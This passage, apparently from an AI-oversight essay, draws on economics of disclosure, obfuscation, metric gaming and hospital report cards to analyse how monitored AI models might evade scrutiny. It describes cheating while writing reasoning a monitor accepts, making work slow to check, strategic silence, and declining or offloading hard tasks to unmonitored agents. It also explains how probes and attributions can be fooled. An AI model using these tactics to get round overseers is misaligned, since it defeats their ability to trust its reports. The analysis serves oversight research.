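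Jovanovic concluded that a free market produces too much disclosure. In the example, certificates change how much each seller is paid but not the quality of the goods. Four-fifths of the sellers spend 10 each, so sellers as a group net 42 on average instead of the 50 they would get if nobody bought certificates. Only those above 60 are better off. Sellers between 20 and 60 would prefer a market without certificates, but once others buy them, they must do the same or buyers will assume their goods are among the worst. Jovanovic recommended that governments subsidise sales *without* disclosure and found no support for making disclosure compulsory. He also warned that the results seem to depend on his assumption that sellers can't misrepresent anything. Overseers of language models should not assume this about the models.

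Readers may also be less suspicious than the theory assumes. Suppose a share *n* of buyers takes silence to mean average quality, the rest work out what it means, and the market price is the average of what they would all pay. Sellers then stay silent if their quality is below 100n / (1 + n). If a fifth of buyers are this trusting, the cutoff is about 17. If all of them are, it rises to 50, and only the better half of sellers disclose their quality. A monitor that looks only for warning signs is even more trusting than these buyers, because it takes silence to mean that nothing is wrong.

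### Making yourself slow to inspect

A seller doesn't have to choose between proof and silence. Another option is to answer every question in a way that takes all afternoon.

Ellison and Wolitzky (2012) point out in *A search cost model of obfuscation* that anyone who has shopped for a mattress can easily doubt that firms disclose everything relevant. Stores get manufacturers to sell them the same mattress under different names to make prices hard to compare. Banks spread their charges over long lists of fees. Economists call this *obfuscation*, and it can be passive, as when a firm doesn't build a web page that would help customers.

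Ellison and Wolitzky wanted to explain why a single firm would make shopping tedious on its own. Sellers as a group would like shopping to be tedious, since they can all charge more if customers don't shop around, but a group able to agree on that could just agree on prices.

In their model, several firms sell the same product. Some shoppers know every price. The others have to spend time at a shop to learn its price, and they don't know how long that will take until they get there. Each extra minute of shopping bothers them slightly more than the one before. Suppose *t* minutes of shopping is as annoying as losing t²/100 dollars. A 20-minute visit is then as bad as losing $4, and a second brings the total to $16, so the second adds $12. If a shop drags out the first visit to 30 minutes, another 20-minute visit would add $16 instead. The shop can then charge up to $4 more before the customer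 leaves to get another quote.

Any firm at the top of the price range can therefore gain by slightly raising both its price and its delay. The top of the range rises until it reaches the monopoly price, even if each extra minute annoys customers only slightly more than the last. If obfuscation is free for firms, better search technology may not lower prices at all. For example, if the internet cuts the unavoidable part of a visit by ten minutes, firms can add ten minutes of delay.

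In a second version, every minute is equally annoying, but shoppers don't know how long a quote should take. A builder who spends two hours discussing a new kitchen leads the customer to expect the next builder to take two hours too.

A monopolist has no reason to obfuscate, because its customers have nowhere else to go. So competition makes obfuscation worthwhile here, though it usually gets credit for openness. If obfuscation costs firms something, those with the lowest prices don't do it. Among the rest, obfuscation can rise or fall as prices increase, so a regulator can't tell which firms charge more by how confusing their prices are.

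Letting shoppers see the delay in advance and avoid it would not necessarily help. Ellison and Wolitzky describe a 2010 model by Wilson in which shoppers can do this. A firm that makes shopping there tedious leaves the ordinary shoppers to its rival, which then concentrates on them and raises its prices, and both firms can end up better off.

A better protection is the ability to give up partway through. Ellison and Wolitzky's main model leaves this out, though they admit that real customers wouldn't wait forever for a bank's only telephone clerk. An overseer of AI systems can usually give up by rejecting any work it can't check in the time available, but it then also rejects good work that is hard to explain, like that of Grossman's ulcer doctor.

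### How high stakes spoil a measure

A measure can become less informative even if nobody withholds anything. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) consider people who differ in their *natural action*, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and their *gaming ability*, which determines how easily they can raise that action to impress someone.

Suppose a search engine is designed to rank two websites by relevance. Site A has a relevance of 60 and a gaming ability of 10. Site B has a relevance of 50 and a gaming ability of 30. The search engine measures each site's relevance plus its gaming ability times the strength of the incentive.

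| Strength of incentive | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 65 | 65 |
| 1 | 70 | 80 |

If both sites were equally good at gaming the score, the search engine could subtract the same amount from each and lose nothing. Because they differ, the observed score reflects gaming ability more and relevance less as the stakes rise.

Frankel and Kartik also found that showing people's actions to more observers can make those actions less informative to the observers who were already watching. The Frontier Model Forum has a similar reason for not recommending that companies publish their models' CoTs.

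In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), they ask what the reader should do about it. The reader sees *x* and assigns an outcome, such as a ranking or a loan, of βx plus a constant. A person with natural action η and gaming ability γ responds by producing

x = η + mβγ

where *m* is how easy the data are to manipulate. The reader wants the outcome to match η. In the simplest case, η and γ are unrelated, each has a variance of 1, and *m* is 1. With the best constant, the average squared error is then

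(1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term is the error from responding too little to real differences between people, and the second is the gaming that gets through.

| Weight β | What the reader is doing | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignoring the data | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | Committing to the best weight | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | Re-estimating until the weight fits the data | 0.32 |
| 1 | Taking the data at face value | 1.00 |

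In this example, taking the data at face value is as bad as ignoring them. A reader who keeps adjusting the weight on the data as behaviour changes ends up at 0.68, which is better but still too high. The best weight is 0.59, but it is hard to stick to because the data people produce in response would justify 0.74, and raising the weight leads to more gaming.

A bank in a competitive market may be unable to limit its use of credit data, since rivals that use the data fully would win its best customers. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) suggests getting around this by having an intermediary reduce the data to a score. The decision-maker prefers a well-designed score to seeing all the data, because it can't overreact to what it doesn't see.

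OpenAI's rule against grading the CoT amounts to setting β to zero during training. In Frankel and Kartik's model that would be pointless, because the reader would have perfect information but never use it. But a developer can use the information outside training, for instance to stop an agent partway through a task. The trade-off returns to the extent that such uses affect which models the developer keeps.

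The effort people put into raising their scores often does some good, but so far we have assumed that it is pure waste. For example, a restaurant can get better reviews by improving its food as well as by paying for them.

### Scoring rules that reward real effort

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) works out exactly when an evaluator can get the useful kind of effort. In the paper's model, a person divides a fixed budget of effort among several activities. The evaluator can't see the activities, only *features* such as test scores, and each feature goes up with some weighted sum of the efforts. The evaluator announces a rule that turns the features into a grade, and the person then divides their effort in whatever way earns the highest grade.

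Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to a student's test score and an hour of cheating adds 3. Any rule that rewards a higher score will lead the student to cheat, so changing how much the test counts won't help.

Now the teacher also grades homework. An hour of studying adds 2 points to both the test and the homework, while an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test alone. If the test has a weight of *w* and the homework 1 − *w*, studying adds 2 points to the grade and cheating adds 3*w*. Studying therefore raises the grade more as long as the test counts for less than two-thirds of it.

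Kleinberg and Raghavan's own example adds a third activity, copying homework answers from the internet. Suppose an hour of this adds 3 points to the homework and nothing to the test. The student can now gain points on either the test or the homework faster by dishonest means than by studying. The teacher can still get the student to study by making the test count for between one-third and two-thirds of the grade. If the test and homework count equally, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade, and an hour of either dishonest activity adds 1.5.

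This stops working if dishonesty becomes efficient enough. To replace an hour of studying without lowering either score, the student needs 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying. That is 80 minutes in total, so there is nothing to gain. If each dishonest activity added 5 points an hour, the student would need only 24 minutes of each, or 48 minutes in total, leaving 12 minutes to raise the scores further. The student would then never choose to study, whatever weights the teacher picked.

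The general condition has the same form. Let α_ji be how much a unit of effort on activity *j* contributes to feature *i*. For the activity the evaluator wants, find the smallest total effort, spread over any activities, that does at least as well on every feature:

κ_j = min Σ_k y_k, subject to Σ_k α_ki y_k ≥ α_ji for every feature i, with every y_k ≥ 0

κ_j can't be more than 1, because one unit of the activity itself always qualifies. If κ_j is less than 1, some other mixture of activities produces equal or better features for less effort, and no rule that rewards higher features can get anyone to do *j*. If κ_j equals 1, some such rule can get them to put all their effort into it. Kleinberg and Raghavan also proved that whenever any such rule works, a weighted sum of the features works too, and a computer can find the weights efficiently.

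Suppose a grader scores an AI system on whether its tests pass and whether a monitor finds its reasoning acceptable. If the system can match honest work on both scores with less effort by cheating and writing reasoning the monitor accepts, the result implies that no reweighting of the two scores will make honest work the better strategy. The developer also needs to score something that honest work improves with little or no extra effort and the cheat doesn't improve, such as performance on further tests that the system never sees.

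The model assumes that the evaluator knows how effort turns into features, and that the people being graded know the rule and respond to it perfectly. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes some of these assumptions. Its agents may not fully understand the classifier, and they put in enough effort to pass with reasonably high probability instead of always trying to score higher. That seems closer to what happens under a monitor that either raises a flag or doesn't.

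### Keeping the rule vague

Keeping a rule secret might stop people from gaming it. In 1830 Jeremy Bentham argued for not revealing what civil service examinations would cover, so that candidates would have to learn everything. Kleinberg and Raghavan are doubtful about secrecy because people can work out a secret rule by watching the decisions it leads to, and until they do, insiders who know how the system works have an advantage over everyone else.

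*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) studies a kind of vagueness that largely avoids this objection. The evaluator announces two possible rules and says that a coin toss will decide between them. The result can't leak because nobody knows it yet. The coin toss protects the evaluator in the same way that it protects a player in matching pennies.

Suppose a teacher wants students to learn both algebra and geometry, and each student has ten hours to prepare for the exam. Some students earn 10 marks for each hour of algebra and 8 for each hour of geometry. For others it's the reverse, and the teacher can't tell which are which. If the teacher announces that both subjects count equally, a student who is better at algebra spends all ten hours on it, gets 100 in algebra and 0 in geometry, and averages 50.

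If a coin toss decides which subject counts, a student who spends all ten hours on algebra will get either 100 or 0. A student who cares only about the average mark will still do this. But suppose the student is *risk-averse*, meaning that each extra mark matters less than the one before, and values a result at the square root of the marks. The best plan is then about 5.6 hours of algebra and 4.4 of geometry, which gives a mark of 56 if algebra counts and 36 if geometry does.

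The student is worse off, though, because the new gamble is worth as much to them as a guaranteed mark of 45, compared with 50 under the announced rule. An employer who used this scheme would have to raise pay to make up the difference. Ederer and colleagues mostly study when the better-balanced effort is worth the extra pay.

The teacher doesn't know which subject each student finds harder, so paying extra for that subject would mean letting students choose between payment schemes. Students who like geometry would then choose the scheme with the geometry bonus and ignore algebra. Ederer and colleagues proved that no menu of announced, simple linear schemes gets both kinds of student to work on both subjects, even if their preferences are very slight.

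The coin toss is worse than an announced rule if any of the following holds:

- The evaluator knows which task each person finds easier, and can simply pay more for the other one.
- People find both tasks equally easy, so there is no preference for them to exploit.
- They don't mind risk enough to spread their effort.
- The evaluator doesn't care enough about balance.

It works best if people's hidden preferences are weak, if they strongly dislike risk and the evaluator measures performance accurately, or if errors in measuring the two tasks are small or positively correlated. In extreme versions of these cases, the evaluator does almost as well as if it knew everyone's preferences. An announced contract could do better still if it were elaborate enough, but Ederer and colleagues set such contracts aside as too hard to describe and understand.

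The condition about risk matters for AI because standard reinforcement learning pushes a system towards the highest *average* score. Tossing a coin between two scoring rules on each attempt gives the same average as using the mean of the two every time, so the system has no reason to hedge and the randomness only makes training noisier. Developers could make a system risk-averse by having each extra point of score add less reward than the last. Even without risk aversion, vagueness could help if it kept a system from recognising which measure was in use and tailoring its behaviour to that one. That would be ordinary secrecy, and Kleinberg and Raghavan's objection about leaks would apply to it.

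### Conditions for openness and for hiding

| | Openness tends to pay if | Hiding tends to pay if |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | The reader knows there was something to disclose | Many honest parties have nothing to disclose |
| Proof | It is cheap, and a false account fails | It is expensive, or a false account passes too |
| Reading time | The reader can reject what takes too long to check | The reader gets tired and accepts it |
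| Gaming ability | Everyone has about the same | Some have much more than others |
| Real effort | It raises several measures at once | Gaming matches every measure for less effort |
| Stakes | Little depends on the measure | A lot depends on it |

An overseer can do something about most of these problems by running better checks, adding measures, rejecting work it can't follow and excluding some of what it reads from the reward. Honest silence, where a capable model leaves out steps it doesn't need, is harder to deal with. A developer can ask the model to write those steps out, but it would then be composing an account for the reader, and a system with something to hide could do the same.

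## What firms, hospitals and restaurants do when they are read

Listed American companies file annual reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which for years logged the internet addresses that downloaded each filing. Researchers can use this log to see how companies' writing changed as software began to read it.

### Annual reports for machines

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, analysed 324,607 annual and quarterly reports from 2004 onwards. They counted an IP address as a machine if it downloaded the filings of more than 50 companies in a day. Five of the ten biggest machine downloaders were quantitative hedge funds, which trade on patterns that software finds in data.

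Software can parse a filing more easily if, for instance, its tables have headings and are separate from the text. Companies whose filings were downloaded more often by machines over the previous year filed reports that were easier to parse. For each additional standard deviation of machine downloads, ease of parsing was 0.18 to 0.24 standard deviations higher. (A standard deviation measures how widely a quantity typically varies.) Other downloads made no difference.

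The researchers used a change in how software measures tone to test whether machine readers also affected companies' choice of words. Researchers and investors had long counted words from Harvard's general-purpose list of negative words, which suits finance badly because it includes ordinary accounting terms such as "liability". In 2011, the finance researchers Loughran and McDonald published a list made for financial reports, and it became the leading one for software.

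If companies wrote more cheerfully only because business was improving after the financial crisis, words on both lists should have become rarer. If they were writing for the software, the decline should have been mainly in words on the new list, started after 2011, and been largest at the companies whose writing machines read most.

The second explanation fits the data much better. Until 2011, the gap between the two word counts moved in parallel for the companies with the most and the fewest machine downloads. After that it diverged, and each additional standard deviation of machine downloads was associated with a further drop of about 0.1 percentage points in the share of words from the new list. That is about 5% of the average, or ten fewer negative words in a 10,000-word filing that would otherwise have 200. The heavily downloaded companies did not cut back on Harvard's negative words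 in the same way. Among the words that only the new list counts as negative, the use of "restatement", "declined" and "misstatement" fell the most in percentage terms.

The new list had been available as a working paper since 2009, so 2011 is an imperfect starting date. Companies may also have written "restatement" less often because they had fewer restatements, but the result held when Cao and colleagues controlled for restatements, restructurings and forced departures of chief executives.

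Companies that would soon need outside money avoided the listed words more than others did, and companies in industries prone to lawsuits avoided them less. The payoff view predicts both results, because a company that needs investors gains more from a favourable reading and a company likely to be sued risks more by sounding too optimistic.

The problem continued after the software improved. In 2018, Google released BERT, a language model that considers how the words in a sentence relate to each other. Over the next year or so, companies whose investors had more AI expertise reduced their share of sentences that BERT rates as negative, relative to other companies. Managers had apparently adapted their voices too. On earnings calls between 2010 and 2016, voice-analysis software rated managers as sounding more positive at companies with more machine readers, even after the researchers controlled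 for how good the earnings were.

So these companies made their reports easier for software to parse but less candid about bad news, at least as measured by word counts. A developer who tracked only how easy a model's chain of thought was to follow could miss a similar loss of candour.

The study doesn't show that companies left out facts. A person who reads "we corrected last year's accounts" learns as much as one who reads "restatement". The best evidence of lost information is that the word count became worse at predicting share returns after 2011, but published trading signals often weaken because investors start to trade on them. A cheerful tone may also be harmless. *More Than Human*, a study of earnings calls from 2015 to 2024, found that AI-written language was more positive but didn't seem to help managers mislead investors. Managers with stronger reasons to mislead used less of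 it.

### Figures that readers can check

Cao, Liang and Moon (2023), in *Machine Readership and Financial Reporting Decisions*, found nearly the opposite for financial statements, where companies with more machine readers seemed to misreport less.

A manager who inflates sales can adjust a few other figures so that a simple formula does not flag them. Software that compares many figures may still detect that sales have grown much faster than the number of employees. With 20 figures, there are 190 pairs to keep consistent. Kleinberg and Raghavan's model predicts honest effort in this kind of situation, because matching every measure by cheating takes more work than it saves.

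A rise of one standard deviation in the machine share of downloads was associated with a 10% lower estimated risk of a restatement and a 31% lower chance of a high-risk rating. But these estimates come from a machine-learning model of the kind investors might use, so perhaps companies had only learned to appear low-risk to such models. The researchers therefore checked actual misstatements, which were also less likely. This is better evidence, although it leaves out misstatements that nobody has found.

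They also found that large retailers' estimated misreporting fell once investors could buy satellite data about them. Retailers have much less control over what satellite images show than over what their annual reports say.

Readers can also make hiding easier by filling in gaps. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* examined managers' voluntary forecasts from 2021 to 2023. After ChatGPT came out, companies whose analysts had technical backgrounds reduced how often they published forecasts, relative to other companies, by 19.8% of the average rate. The researchers suggest this is because a chatbot may invent a forecast for a company that published none. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 about companies' forecasts 10,000 times, it often made such mistakes, especially for companies that had withheld information. Investors could then confuse a silent company with one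 that had announced good news.

That explanation is plausible but far from certain. The researchers couldn't see who used ChatGPT, so they relied on analysts' backgrounds. They acknowledge that other mechanisms may have contributed. They found that investors processed the published information faster, but found no evidence that share prices contained more information overall.

By 2026, some companies were drafting filings so that AI models would miss or play down unwelcome information, according to Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026). Bradford Levy of the University of Chicago has students practise this in class. They may move sections around but not rewrite them, which can work because some models pay less attention to the middle of a document. Other students then try to undo the bias. A patient person could still find everything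 in these filings, even if an AI model would miss some of it.

### Selling what the ranking leaves out

Pricewatch.com, an early price-comparison site, ranked small online sellers of computer parts by price. Its categories specified the size and speed of a memory module, but not its quality or warranty. *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet* (Ellison and Ellison, 2009) found that the site made demand for some products extremely sensitive to price. But sellers responded by making their offers harder to compare, and demand for other products was much less sensitive.

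One such method is to advertise a poor module at a low price and offer a better one after the customer clicks. Suppose a seller loses $1 on each basic module but makes $15 on each upgrade. If one customer in ten upgrades, the seller loses $9 on the other nine and makes $6 overall. A seller who lists only the better module makes almost nothing, because it appears so far down the page that few customers see it.

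The ranking pushes sellers towards making their profit on whatever it leaves out, even though every price in it is true and customers can easily understand it. Similarly, if a grader rewards passing tests and a clear explanation, the system has a reason to skimp on everything else.

Banks can fully disclose a product's most important feature and still make it hard to work out. *Catering to investors through product complexity* (Célérier and Vallée, 2016) used text analysis to measure the complexity of 55,000 payoff formulas for *structured products* sold to European households between 2002 and 2010. A structured product is an investment whose return depends on conditions, such as how far a share index falls, and its *headline rate* is what the investor earns if everything goes well.

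Suppose a product pays 8% after a year unless the index falls sharply, in which case the investor loses 40%. If the chance of a sharp fall is 15%, the average return is

0.85 × 8% − 0.15 × 40% = 0.8%

A savings account at 2% would do better on average, but its headline rate looks much worse. Buyers can work out from the formula exactly when they will lose money, but not how likely that is.

More complex products had higher headline rates and were riskier. Célérier and Vallée also found that these products were more profitable for banks and did worse for investors. Banks were more eager to issue them when interest rates were low, which is when an 8% headline rate is most attractive.

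These are correlations, and some complex products may suit investors with unusual needs. Aghamolla and Smith (2022), in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, note that managers sometimes use complexity to obscure and sometimes to give more precise information. They found that complexity doesn't steadily rise or fall with a firm's performance, so an investor can't treat a complicated report as a reliable sign of trouble.

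### What readers make of silence and complexity

Researchers rarely know what a silent seller in a market was hiding, but in a laboratory they know because they assign the private information themselves. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't and can choose whether to reveal it. According to the unraveling argument, nearly every sender should reveal it.

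Instead, senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. This was a good strategy because many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence. When asked what they expected other players to do, senders on average predicted receivers' behaviour accurately, but many receivers misjudged what silence meant. Receivers needed repeated feedback to become suspicious enough.

An AI monitor that is never told which of the cases it cleared were bad is like a receiver without feedback. The developer may have the same problem, because finding a missed case usually requires a source of information other than the monitor.

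In another experiment, described in *Complex Disclosure* (2018), the same researchers made senders tell the truth but let them choose how complicated to make their reports. A sender who had to report the number 4, for example, could write "4" or a long string of numbers that added up to 4. Senders chose complex reports more than half the time. This mostly helped them, because receivers made systematic mistakes when reading the reports.

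The 2018 draft of *Complex Disclosure* concluded that receivers knew senders were using complexity to hide bad news and still got the answers wrong. The version published in 2022 concludes more tentatively that receivers may have been naive about why senders used complexity, or overconfident about their own ability to work through it. A warning might help naive receivers, but overconfident ones would need to find out how often they get the answer wrong. Telling an AI monitor to "be suspicious of confusing reasoning" may therefore not be enough.

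### Grades in restaurant windows

In 1998, Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. This is perhaps the most famous case of disclosure leading to improvement. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospitalizations for foodborne illness fell. Customers switching to cleaner restaurants could not fully explain the health gains, which suggests that restaurants also cleaned their kitchens.

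The researchers estimated the drop in hospitalisations at 20% by comparing Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that this result did not hold with better data and methods. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit southern California in the years before grading began. When it ended, hospitalisations fell sharply across the region, so Los Angeles would have improved relative to northern California even without grade cards.

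The original method showed the same apparent benefit in other southern counties, none of which had changed its grading. The critics also found that the original analysis had left out a common foodborne pathogen and covered too few years. Because a handful of outbreaks caused most of the hospitalisations, it is easy to mistake the end of an outbreak for the effect of a policy.

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the drop was still there when they compared Los Angeles with central and northern California, but agreed that it was insignificant compared with the rest of southern California. The data would look like this if restaurants in neighbouring counties had also cleaned up, or if the outbreak explained the whole drop.

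The health benefit is therefore unproven, but nobody has shown that it was zero. Ho and colleagues acknowledge in *The False Promise of Simple Information Disclosure* that the study designs that avoid false positives can't reliably detect even quite large effects.

The rise in inspection scores may reflect cleaner kitchens or more lenient grading. *Fudging the Nudge*, a study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten places, found serious flaws in how grading works. The Transparency Policy Project summarises evidence of grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York, and says inspectors may have become more lenient over time. Similarly, if a developer adjusts a monitor whenever engineers complain about false alarms, a model's scores could improve because the monitor has become more lenient.

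Later evidence from San Francisco makes it more plausible that restaurants respond to customers. According to *Digitizing Disclosure*, showing hygiene scores on the review site Yelp lowered people's intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%, relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants lowered it by a further 9%. Restaurants with an alert were less likely to get a second one.

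Restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona, could choose whether to have their inspection grade posted online. Bederson, Jin and colleagues found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade. Restaurants with worse results generally posted less often, but among those with an A, the best posted less often than the weaker ones. Diners who avoided every restaurant without a posted grade would therefore have missed some of the cleanest in the county. The researchers think the best restaurants were showing confidence by not posting.

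### Patients who never reach the report card

In the 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates from coronary bypass surgery for each hospital and surgeon. Surgeons can lower their death rates by operating better or by choosing healthier patients.

Suppose a surgeon sees 80 ordinary patients and 20 severely ill ones. After surgery, 1% of the ordinary patients and 10% of the severely ill patients die. If the severely ill patients are treated with drugs instead, 15% of them die.

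| | Operates on everyone | Turns away the severely ill |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths after surgery | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Death rate on the report card | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| Expected deaths among all 100 patients | 2.8 | 3.8 |

The report card improves by almost two-thirds, while one more patient dies.

Report cards can allow for this by comparing how many of a surgeon's patients die with how many such patients would be expected to die. But suppose a surgeon has twenty severely ill patients whose records all show a 10% risk of death, and can tell that the risk is actually 5% for ten of them and 15% for the other ten. If the surgeon operates only on the ten at lower risk, half as many will die, on average, as the records predict, even though the surgeon is no better at surgery than before.

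Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better*, tested for this with national data from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. They followed patients at risk of needing heart surgery, not only those who had it, so surgeons couldn't improve the measured results by turning people away. Hospitals in the two states performed fewer bypass operations on severely ill patients and gave them less effective treatments that the report cards didn't cover.

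The report cards also did some good by improving the match between patients and hospitals. On balance, though, Dranove and colleagues found that the cards increased the use of medical resources and worsened health, particularly for sicker patients. They concluded that the cards did harm at least in the short run, which leaves open whether better surgery eventually made up for it.

Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012), which cites a study by Chen and Meinecke alongside Dranove's, reports that both patient selection and real improvements in quality appear when report cards are public. Keeping the cards private might therefore remove the reason to improve along with the reason to turn patients away.

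An AI agent may be able to choose its cases too, by declining hard tasks or passing them to an unmonitored agent. Developers can copy Dranove's method by counting every task they assigned, including those the agent declined or passed on.

### Why the outcomes differed

| Case | What readers could check | A way to look better without being better | Whether obscurity was costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of company filings | Which words the company used | Choose different words | Mostly not |
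| Financial statements | Figures against each other and outside data | Falsify many figures consistently | Software could read complex statements anyway |
| Memory modules | The advertised price | Advertise a poor module | Customers had to click to learn more |
| Structured products | The headline rate | Add risky conditions | Complex products were more profitable |
| Restaurant hygiene | An inspector's grade | Benefit from a lenient inspector | Not always, since some of the best stayed silent |
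| Heart surgery | Deaths after operations | Turn away the sickest patients | Patients turned away didn't count |

Whether readers could check the thing they cared about seems to have mattered more than whether they could check anything at all. Investors can count negative words perfectly, but word counts are a poor substitute for knowing how the business is doing. Prices on Pricewatch and counts of deaths on the operating table were also accurate, but they were poor substitutes for what readers cared about. The financial statements were different because a lie in one figure could show up in another, or in data that the company hadn't produced.

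Readers seldom punished obscurity without help. Receivers in the laboratory needed feedback to do so, and the Yelp alert worked partly because somebody else had already identified the bad restaurants. This counts against the idea that scrutiny alone will lead to openness, though the Maricopa restaurants show what could go wrong if developers built a monitor that too readily treated silence as a bad sign.

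The comparison is rough, because the cases also differ in how much money was at stake, how long researchers studied them and how well they could establish causes. The evidence from company filings covers many years and includes a plausible natural experiment, while the claim about restaurants and hospitals is based on a few years of evidence from one region.

### How far the comparison carries to trained models

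Managers make their decisions outside the annual report, so they can change its wording without affecting those decisions. A reasoning model, by contrast, does part of its work in its CoT, so disguising the text could make the model worse at the task. The evidence from filings therefore applies better to a model's answers and summaries than to CoT reasoning that it needs to do the task. It may apply more widely as models come to need their CoTs less.

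Companies also benefit directly from a favourable reading, through a higher share price or cheaper loans. A model whose CoT is left out of the reward gets no such incentive from the reward. Companies are therefore most comparable to models whose CoT is graded directly or used for selection.

The sizes of these effects are a poor guide to how much a model would adapt in training. A company files only four reports a year, lawyers review them, and its managers can go to prison for lying, whereas a model in training makes a vast number of attempts and risks only a loss of reward. Both differences suggest that a model could adapt faster and further. But a manager who hears about a new word list can change the next report at once, while reinforcement learning can reinforce an evasion only after the model has happened to produce one.

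Developers have a big advantage over economists because they can run the experiment themselves on two copies of a model, whereas Cao and colleagues had to wait for someone to publish a word list.

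## How far a model's internals can vary behind the same behaviour

A neural network computes its decisions in the same activations that a probe reads, so its internals might seem harder to make misleading than a company's annual report. If only one internal arrangement could produce a given behaviour, no pressure could make the internals misleading without changing the behaviour.

A great many internal arrangements can produce the same behaviour. A reward that depends only on behaviour scores them all equally, so even a slight additional influence can determine which one the model ends up with. That influence might be a penalty on what a probe finds, or the random numbers that training starts from.

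Training will not necessarily make a model's internals misleading. There is good evidence that explanations of a network can be wrong even when nobody has tried to distort them, and that people can make them wrong on purpose. The evidence that ordinary training makes them wrong is much weaker, and most of it concerns probes that go out of date.

### A loan model with a redundant input

In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) imagine a bank that scores loan applicants by gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and income, suitably scaled:

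score = 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income

This discriminates severely against women. Suppose the bank adds a third input, the tax each applicant pays, which is always 40% of income. For every real applicant, 0.4 × income − tax is zero, so the bank can add any multiple of it to the formula without changing anyone's score.

| Version | Gender | Income | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
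| Smallest possible weights | 0.9 | 0.086 | 0.034 |
| Trained from starting weights of 1 for income and tax | 0.9 | −0.12 | 0.55 |
| Original plus 1,000 × (0.4 × income − tax) | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1,000 |

People often explain a model by its *gradient*, which is how much the output changes if one input rises slightly and the others stay the same. In a linear formula like this one, the gradient is the list of weights. Gender makes up 90% of the total weight in the original (ignoring minus signs) and less than 0.1% in the last version, although women score exactly as badly in both.

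Anders and colleagues chose the multiple of 1,000 deliberately, but training can produce the third version without anyone intending it. Suppose the bank trains a model to reproduce the original scores, starting with weights of 1 for income and tax. Each training step changes the tax weight by 0.4 times as much as the income weight, because tax is 0.4 times income for every applicant. Training stops when the weights reach −0.12 for income and 0.55 for tax, which give the right scores. Anyone reading these weights would conclude that a higher income lowers an applicant's score. That would be true only if income rose while tax stayed the same, which never happens in the data.

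Developers often add a small penalty on large weights. Here, that would produce the second version, whose weights describe the model reasonably well. A penalty on gender's share of the weights would favour something like the last version. Extra training pressure can therefore make the weights more or less informative, depending on what it rewards.

A simple test still works on all four versions. Changing an applicant's gender from −1 to 1 while keeping everything else the same raises the score by 1.8 in each version.

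### Explanations that mislead without any pressure

*Feature attribution* methods give each input a number for how much it contributed to the output. Two of the most popular, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, compare a case with a baseline, such as the average applicant or an all-black image. Both are *complete*, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output for the baseline. They are also *linear*, meaning that if a model just adds up separate functions of each input, each input gets the attribution it would have had by itself.

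Attributions that meet these requirements can still hide what people usually want to know, which is how changing an input would change the output. Suppose a loan model uses only income, and the baseline is an income of zero. One version adds a point for every thousand dollars, so an applicant who earns $50,000 scores 50. Another adds two points per thousand up to $40,000 and subtracts three per thousand above that, so the same applicant scores 80 − 30 = 50. Completeness forces the attribution for income to be 50 in both versions, even though a raise would increase the applicant's score in the first and lower it in the second.

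Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Suppose someone uses a complete and linear method to decide which of two ways a model behaves near a particular case. In the worst case,

true positive rate + true negative rate ≤ 1

which is no better than tossing a coin. The theorem assumes that the baseline includes cases outside the neighbourhood of interest, and that the model could have taken any of a wide range of shapes built from straight pieces. Neural networks of reasonable size can do so.

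A worst case might never come up in practice, so the researchers also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment, even though nobody had tried to make these networks hard to explain. Simpler methods, such as the gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data but were also close to random guessing on images.

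People can still find out how a model behaves. The attributions are correct for linear models, and the gradient is reliable for small enough changes. Anyone who can run the model can also try the change. Suppose a model's output never changes faster than its inputs, and an auditor wants to know whether changing one input by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, five random queries would detect this 92% of the time. But the number of queries needed grows quickly with the number of inputs. For ten inputs that may act together, the auditor would need about 20,000.

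*Feature visualization* has a similar weakness. Researchers use it to find out what a unit in an image network detects, by generating an image that activates the unit as strongly as possible. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an ordinary network processes these images the same way as photographs. If a generated image shows what the network detects in a cat, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats do. In the first two-thirds of the network's layers, generated images and photographs of the same thing produced activations about as different as photographs of unrelated things did. The activations became more similar only in the last third.

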